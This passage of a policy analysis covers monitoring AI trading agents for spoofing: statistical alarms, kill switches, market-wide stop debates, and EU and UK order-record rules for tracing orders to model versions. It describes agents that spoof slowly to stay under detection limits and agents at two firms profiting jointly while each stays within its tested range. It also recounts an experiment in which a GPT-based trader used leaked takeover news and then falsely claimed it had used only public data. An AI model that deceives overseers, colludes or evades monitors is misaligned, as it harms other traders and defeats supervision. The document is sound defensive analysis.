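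More frequent readings don't necessarily help. Suppose the firm takes a reading every hour of an 8.5-hour trading day. Hourly counts are noisier relative to their mean, so a shift of one standard deviation in the daily count is only about 0.34 of a standard deviation in the hourly count. With the same settings, the firm would take about 81 trading hours, or nine and a half days, to detect this shift, almost as long as with daily readings, and would get 8.5 times as many false alarms. Hourly readings do help with large changes, since a shift of five standard deviations in the daily count takes about five hours to detect and the firm could stop the agent on the same day.

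### From restriction to restart

Stopping an agent is a drastic response to a statistical signal, so the firm could first restrict the agent at a lower limit. If the monitor does this when S exceeds 3, it will respond to a shift of one standard deviation after about six days instead of ten. Across 500 algorithms, it will also wrongly restrict eight or nine a day. That is tolerable if the restriction is mild, such as a lower cap on order size or a minimum time before the agent can cancel a large order.

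The restriction changes the agent's behaviour. If suspicious cancellations fall after the firm lowers the size cap, the agent may never have been manipulating the market, or its false bids may now be too small to be worth placing. The reviewer should therefore judge the orders placed before the restriction, and should not lift the restriction merely because cancellations have returned to normal.

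At the higher limit, the firm uses the kill function, which doesn't sell the shares the agent holds. If the agent holds 5,000 shares when it stops, the firm is exposed to any fall in their price. The firm needs a simple strategy, tested in advance, to sell them gradually or keep quoting in small size.

The reviewer then has to work out why the conduct changed. If the tested baseline would have placed the same orders in the same conditions, the market has probably changed, and the firm needs to test a wider range of conditions. Otherwise the cause lies in the agent's weights, memory, prompts or data. An alarm alone probably doesn't give the firm reasonable suspicion, because so many are false. But once the reviewer finds bids that seem to have had no honest purpose, the firm can't wait for a full explanation before reporting them.

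Someone who isn't paid from the agent's profits should decide whether to restart it. If the agent misbehaved, the firm has to go back to an earlier version, remove the suspect orders from the training data and repeat the full tests. If the alarm was false, the agent can return at once with S reset to zero. The firm will be tempted to widen the range after every false alarm, but should do so only after testing the baseline in the new conditions, because a series of small exceptions could allow conduct that the original range excluded.

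### Harm before the alarm

In the six-day example, the agent made 210 more suspicious cancellations than expected before the alarm. If every extra cancellation was a spoof that earned €15, the firm gained about €3,000 at other traders' expense. A rule could require the firm to set aside such gains during the review, so that it doesn't profit from a slow monitor.

An agent that spoofs less each day can do more harm in total, because it takes longer to detect. If it adds 25 false bids on each calm day, a shift of one standard deviation, it places about 260 before the alarm. If it adds six or seven a day, a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the alarm takes about 139 days on average, and the agent places almost 900 false bids in that time. The firm could lower k to detect small shifts sooner, but it would have to accept more false alarms or slower detection of large shifts.

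### When honest agents look guilty

Suppose that two of the firm's 500 algorithms start spoofing each year and the monitor detects both. If it also raises about 269 false alarms over 250 trading days, slightly more than one a day, only about one alarm in 135 is real. Reviewers who see so many false alarms may stop checking carefully.

Despite this ratio, the firm loses little trading time to false alarms. If each one stops an agent for one day, the firm loses 269 of its 125,000 agent-days, or about 0.2%. It is therefore practical to stop an agent first and review its behaviour afterwards, as long as the alarms arrive separately. A better detector would reduce the reviewers' work but would need its own testing, because one that works in simulation, as Byrd's did, may be less reliable with real market makers, whose behaviour varies much more.

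### Conduct that one firm can't see

A firm can see the whole public order book but usually doesn't know who placed the other orders. This matters when two firms' agents profit from each other's conduct, as they did in the model by Cartea and colleagues. Suppose one agent places large bids and cancels them, and the other sells at the higher price. The first agent may never trade on the opposite side, so its suspicious cancellations don't enter the count. The second agent's record contains only well-timed sales, so both agents can stay within their tested ranges.

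An exchange can connect one member's cancelled bids to another member's sales because it knows which member sent each order. The Market Abuse Regulation requires exchanges to run their own surveillance, and they could tell a firm when its agent repeatedly trades just after another member's cancelled orders. But an exchange has data only on its own market, so if the bids are on one exchange and the sales on another, a regulator would have to combine the data.

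### Stopping many agents at once

Several firms' monitors can raise false alarms at the same time. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 500 shares at the best price, and six of them set their agents' ranges during the same calm quarter. Bad news arrives, everyone cancels orders more often, and all six monitors stop their agents. The best bid shrinks from 5,000 shares to 2,000. A sale of 3,000 shares, which the best bid could have absorbed a minute earlier, now pushes the price down. The remaining four agents cancel more in response, which brings them closer to their limits.

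*BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons, October 2025) reported that Jonathan Hall had told a parliamentary committee that the Bank of England then saw no systemic risk from AI in markets. By February 2026, members of a group that advises the Bank and the FCA on AI were discussing whether agents might act too fast for kill switches and for circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members also asked whether a kill switch could accidentally disrupt critical functions.

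In June, Breeden asked whether markets need a market-wide kill switch to curb or halt trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She raised this as a question for research and did not propose a rule. She noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but said this could change quickly. Her main concern was that agents responding in the same way to the same trigger could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from the original ones.

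A market-wide stop would do little about spoofing. An agent that places a hundred false bids a day in one stock doesn't cause a meltdown, so it would never trigger the stop. Monitoring each agent's conduct wouldn't necessarily prevent the crash that worries Breeden either, because agents can cause it together while each stays within its tested range. She also asked whether designers could build public policy objectives into agents' objective functions. This idea is more directly relevant to manipulation, since penalising spoofing through the agent's reward is a small version of it.

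Hall's public position had become more cautious by November 2026. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reported his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. The Financial Policy Committee, of which Hall is a member, met a week later. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) says that recent incidents had shown a growing risk that agents will depart from what their developers and users intend as they take on more complex tasks. The committee called for robust access controls and monitoring, and for rigorous testing of models and controls. It was discussing operational risk across the financial system and did not set standards for trading agents.

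Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee also considered how agents at different institutions might interact, and that these interactions could cause harm even if each agent worked as intended. The committee thought the use of agents in systemically important functions was limited so far, and wanted safeguards to grow with agents' authority. In the Bank and FCA's October survey, 46% of the firms that answered in full had agents that could act within defined restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy. These figures cover all of finance, but they suggest that many firms already have to decide what an agent may do without approval.

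Firms can make simultaneous stops less dangerous by setting separate ranges for volatile markets and by replacing a stopped agent with a simple strategy that keeps quoting in small size. Some firms need such a strategy anyway, because EU rules generally require a firm with a formal market-making agreement to quote for at least half the trading day. Exchanges could survey their members to find out how many would stop under the same conditions.

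Regulators could also test the stops in simulation. The Bank is working with the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's Bundesbank on Project Logos, which studies AI agents in a simulated market. Business Quarter describes the agents as portfolio managers. Researchers could add market makers with conduct monitors and apply a shock with the monitors on and off. Comparing spreads and price falls would show how much liquidity the monitors remove. Varying the number of firms with the same settings would show when that loss becomes dangerous.

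## Records that tie each order to a model version

When an exchange asks about a suspicious bid, the firm has to find out which version of its agent sent the bid and what that version had learned by then. In the running example, about 250 versions trade in a year, and all may appear under the same code in official records.

### What existing records identify

European regulators already collect a code for the algorithm behind each trade. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, governs the transaction reports that firms send to regulators. It requires the code because algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse".

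Article 8, which also appears in the UK rulebook as the FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, requires an identifier that is "unique for each set of code or trading strategy". Nightly retraining doesn't change the program code, and arguably doesn't change the strategy either, so the firm can keep the same identifier. The article doesn't mention weights, but it does mention a "version of the algorithm", so a firm could probably choose to give each version its own identifier.

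Transaction reports have a more basic gap for spoofing, because they cover only completed trades and a spoofer cancels the false bid. The exchange's own records fill this gap. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), or RTS 24, exchanges record the time and details of every order, change and cancellation so that regulators can reconstruct the order book. Exchanges must keep this data for at least five years (Deutsche Börse, 2025). Each order carries the RTS 22 code, which is the same on every market. A regulator could therefore connect an agent's false bids on one exchange with its sales on another, but the records have no field for the model version.

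Article 28 of RTS 6 requires high-frequency firms to keep detailed records of their own orders, including the RTS 22 algorithm code. The firm in the example may not count as high-frequency. EU law sets the threshold at an average of two messages a second in one instrument, or four across a venue. An agent that sends 20,000 orders in an 8.5-hour day and cancels most of them averages about 1.3 messages a second. Slower firms keep order records under more general rules, which also require an algorithm code but not a version.

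Recent reforms haven't added a model version field to the EU records. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) proposed no changes to either standard and left reform to a wider review meant to reduce the reporting burden. The FCA made final rules on transaction reports and order book data in 2026, so the British and European requirements may diverge.

The German exchanges have gone further by planning a fuller register of algorithms. Eurex's *MiFID II/MiFIR order flagging requirements* (2026) set 9 November 2026 as the start date on that derivatives exchange, and its parent company, Deutsche Börse, planned the same change for its stock market. When a trading firm makes a "substantial update" to an algorithm, as ESMA defines the term, it keeps the existing identifier and files the update against it. Deutsche Börse's *Mini Reporting Handbook* (2026) lists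 the details the firm must supply, including a contact address, the date the update takes effect, a certificate that the update was tested, and whether the test ran on the exchange's, the firm's or a third party's system.

If the firm in the example filed an update every night, the identifier and the date together would identify one version. But the register dates updates only by day, so if staff restored the baseline at noon after an alert, no one could tell from the register which version placed each of that day's orders. The register also holds a certificate, not the model, so it can show that a new version existed but not what that version had learned.

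Eurex's *Algo Flagging* (2014) describes an earlier German rule that required a firm to assign a new flag whenever changed instructions made an algorithm behave differently, but not when it merely switched data suppliers. Giving each nightly version a new flag would have identified it precisely but split the agent's history into 250 pieces a year, making slow drift harder to follow. A permanent identifier with a separate version number would identify each version and keep the agent's history together.

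American records are less specific. The Consolidated Audit Trail, which follows orders for US shares and options from broker to exchange, identifies the broker and the customer's account, but the SEC rule that created it doesn't require an algorithm code. On futures exchanges run by CME, the operator ID attached to an automated order generally identifies the person or team in charge of the system.

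| Record | What it identifies | Does the identifier change after retraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction reports (RTS 22) | The algorithm behind a completed trade | Not necessarily, the rule doesn't mention weights |
| Exchange order records (RTS 24) | The algorithm behind every order, including cancelled ones | Same code as in RTS 22 |
| High-frequency firms' order records (RTS 6, article 28) | The algorithm behind each of the firm's orders | Same code as in RTS 22 |
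| German exchanges' register | The algorithm and the dates of its substantial updates | No, the firm files an update against it |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail | The broker and the customer's account | It has no required algorithm identifier |
| CME operator IDs | The person or team in charge | No |
| India's algorithm IDs | The algorithm the exchange registered | Unclear, because SEBI doesn't define a change in "logic" |

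ESMA says supervisors must be able to link abusive conduct to a specific strategy. The European codes largely allow this, but strategy is too broad a category for an agent that learns.

### What a version record needs

A sufficient version record would let an outsider rebuild the agent as it was when it sent an order. RTS 6 already requires approval records, which are a useful start, but they only describe a change and do not preserve the model.

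| What the firm keeps | What an investigator can establish |
|---|---|
| The weights and their hash | Which model was trading |
| Program code, settings and software versions | How the model's output became an order |
| A snapshot of the training data | Which past orders the version learned from |
| The reward definition | What training encouraged or penalised |
| The starting weights and random seed | Whether the same training gives the same model |
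| Each order's version, inputs and random draw | What the agent observed and how it chose |
| For a language-model agent, the full prompt, memory, tool outputs and supplier's model version | What the model read before it acted |

A hash is a kind of checksum, and if the hashing method is good, nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, so running the program again with the same seed repeats them.

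The hash is useful only if someone outside the firm has a copy, because otherwise an employee could replace the weights and the hash together. Each morning, the firm could put the hashes of all the files into one list and send the exchange the hash of that list. The exchange would learn nothing about the model. If the firm later produced altered files, the hash of their list wouldn't match the exchange's copy.

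For language-model agents, the firm has to save the model's prompts instead of asking it afterwards why it traded, because its answer may be false. Poelzig and Dittrich (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and EU Insider Regulation*, recount a 2023 experiment in which researchers told a GPT-based stock trader not to use inside information, then leaked it news of a takeover. It bought the target's shares, and when the researchers questioned it, it replied that it had used only public data. A saved prompt would show that it had received the takeover news before it traded.

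### From one order to one update

In an invented example, an agent bids for 10,000 shares at €9.99 on its 143rd trading day, sells 500 shares at €10.03 within a second, and then cancels the bid. The exchange's records give the firm's name, the agent's code and the time of each step. The firm's log links the order to version 143, which started trading that morning. It also shows that the agent had 5,000 shares to sell and that the spread was four cents.

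The investigator feeds these inputs to every version since release. The tested baseline has a 0.02 probability of placing the large bid. The probability stays below 0.05 up to version 117, jumps to 0.19 in version 118 and climbs to 0.31 by version 143. A second replay, with the bid already in the book and the shares just sold, shows a similar jump in the probability of cancelling the bid.

Versions 117 and 118 have the same code, settings and reward. Both were trained on 60 days of data, but version 118's window starts and ends one day later, making it the first version trained on data from day 117. Prices moved sharply that day, and the agent cancelled 40 large bids around the time of profitable sales. There may have been a legitimate reason for each cancellation.

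The jump could still be due to chance in training. To check, the investigator retrains version 118 with 20 different seeds, then does the same without the data from day 117. The probability of the large bid ranges from 0.12 to 0.22 with that day's data and from 0.02 to 0.05 without it. The agent therefore learned the pattern from that day's data, without any engineer editing the model.

Drift won't always have such a clear starting point. If the probability had risen by 0.002 every night, it would have reached about the same level by day 143 without any update standing out. The investigator could then show how far the agent had moved from its baseline, but couldn't attribute the change to one night's training.

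### When replay fails

Replay means running a saved version of the model on the inputs it received at the time and checking whether it produces the same order. RTS 6 requires a firm's surveillance system to be able to replay its orders and trades, but this only reproduces events in the market and doesn't reproduce the model's decision. As early as 2014, Eurex observed that supervisors couldn't reproduce trading decisions because the logic and inputs might no longer be available.

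Some of the inputs exist only at the firm. An exchange can reconstruct its order book at 10:42, but the agent may have acted on a copy that was a few milliseconds old. In a fast market, that delay can change which order it sends.

Orders from an agent that learns online are harder to tie to a model version, because the weights behind an order may exist for only a moment. An agent that updates once a second produces 30,600 versions in an 8.5-hour day, and saving them all at 1 GB each would take about 31 TB. The firm could instead save the weights every hour, along with everything the agent observed in between, and recover the weights behind an order by repeating the learning from the last copy saved before it. This works only if every update is reproduced exactly, since a small early difference can grow with each later update.

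Replay can also fail because the agent chooses some actions at random. If version 143 places the large bid with a probability of 0.31, a single replay will produce a different action 69% of the time. A firm that logged the random draw can reproduce the actual order. Without that log, an investigator can only run the version many times and estimate how likely the order was, which may still be enough to show a change in conduct.

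Even the same seed doesn't guarantee the same result on different hardware. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can slightly change the total, and parallel processors may not always use the same order. Usually this makes no difference, but it can reverse a choice between two actions that the agent values almost equally. The firm should therefore replay a sample of recent orders every week and investigate any mismatch while the original machines are still running.

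A supplier may withdraw a rented model before anyone investigates. If the firm kept the logs, it can still prove what the model's inputs and outputs were, but it can't test what the model would have done without a particular note in its memory. ESMA wants outsourcing contracts to give firms access to data, testing documentation and records, which is less than access to a working copy of an old model. A contract could require the supplier to keep each version available for five years, and a supplier that refused would be a poor choice for an agent that picks its own orders.

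### What the records would cost

If each version takes up 1 GB, a generous estimate for an agent trading one stock, the firm would store 250 GB of weights a year, or 1.25 TB over five years. At an assumed price of $0.02 per gigabyte a month, storing all five years of weights would cost $25 a month.

The training data take more space, but consecutive versions share 59 of their 60 days, so the firm can store each day once. If one day of market data and logs takes 5 GB, this comes to 6.25 TB over five years and costs $125 a month. Storing all 60 days again with every version would take 375 TB and cost $7,500 a month. A language-model agent that makes 20,000 decisions a day and reads 20 KB of text for each would add about 100 GB a year.

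A firm with 500 such algorithms would pay about $75,000 a month, or less if the algorithms shared market data. That expense is noticeable but probably doesn't justify going without records. Keeping five-year-old software working is likely to cost more, because engineers have to preserve old libraries and sometimes old hardware.

Shortly before the 2014 German rule took effect, Parsons reported in *Algo flagging looms large in Germany* that traders feared flagging every order would hurt performance and trading volumes. A version record needn't slow an order down, because the order can carry the same short code it does now while the firm writes the rest of the record to a separate log.

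### Proving what the firm knew

In the example, suppose the firm's surveillance system flagged similar orders on day 125 and a compliance officer opened the alert the next morning. The firm then released versions 126 to 143. It could argue that it never ran a version after receiving a warning about it, since version 125 had already stopped trading when the officer read the alert. A firm that retrains nightly can nearly always make this argument. The investigator can rebut it by running all 18 saved later versions on the flagged situations and showing that they would have behaved the same way.

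Records that tie each order to a model version matter most where the law depends on state of mind. An American prosecutor could argue that people who kept releasing an agent after learning that it spoofed had accepted the spoofing. Even in the EU, regulators consider the degree of responsibility when setting penalties, and the criminal offences that EU law requires member states to create concern intentional conduct. The records can also protect a firm, for example by showing that a version passed its tests and that staff stopped it within minutes of the first alert.

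Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, argues that the autonomy and opacity of AI trading strain the legal concepts of causation, foreseeability and intent. Version records would help with causation and foreseeability. Retraining without day 117's data provides evidence of what caused the change, and old test reports show what the firm could have foreseen. The records would help less with opacity, because replay shows what a version does in a given situation but not how its weights produce that behaviour.

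Azzutti would also define manipulation by the harm it does, spread liability across several layers, and have supervisors focus on behaviour. If the law adopted this definition, a regulator could establish manipulation from the exchange's data alone and would need the model less. The regulator would still need the version record to decide whether the trading firm, a supplier or a particular manager was to blame, and whether the fault had been corrected.

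Poelzig and Dittrich consider a "compliance by design" defence for firms whose self-learning systems trade on inside information. If the law extended such a defence to manipulation, version records would help firms use it. The Two Sigma case suggests that the running model can differ from the approved design, so a firm would have to show that its safeguards were working in the version that sent the order.

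### Secrecy and the incentive not to record

A complete version record contains the whole trading strategy, so anyone who stole it could run the strategy. Eurex noted in 2014 that firms were reluctant to explain their strategies even to regulators. Firms should therefore keep the records themselves and share only the daily hash. After a suspicious order, the regulator could check the files against the hash and run the replay on the firm's premises.

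A firm may be better off without good records, and this objection is harder to answer. In the example, the records prove that the firm released 18 manipulative versions after an alert. If it had overwritten the weights every night, it could have said it no longer knew what those versions would do. When the penalty for poor record-keeping is much smaller than the penalty for manipulation, a firm that fears an investigation has a reason to keep few records.

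The daily hash would help, because the exchange would notice a missing one the next morning instead of years later. But the firm could still delete the files afterwards. To deter this, the law could let a regulator presume that a version the firm can't produce would have behaved like the nearest one it can. In the example, the firm would then gain nothing by losing versions 126 to 142. It should be able to rebut the presumption with other evidence, since files are sometimes lost by accident.

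As an easier first check on the German exchanges, supervisors could compare the number of substantial updates a firm has filed for an agent with the number of different weights files it has run. A firm with 250 files and no filed updates would have to explain why it considered none of the changes substantial.
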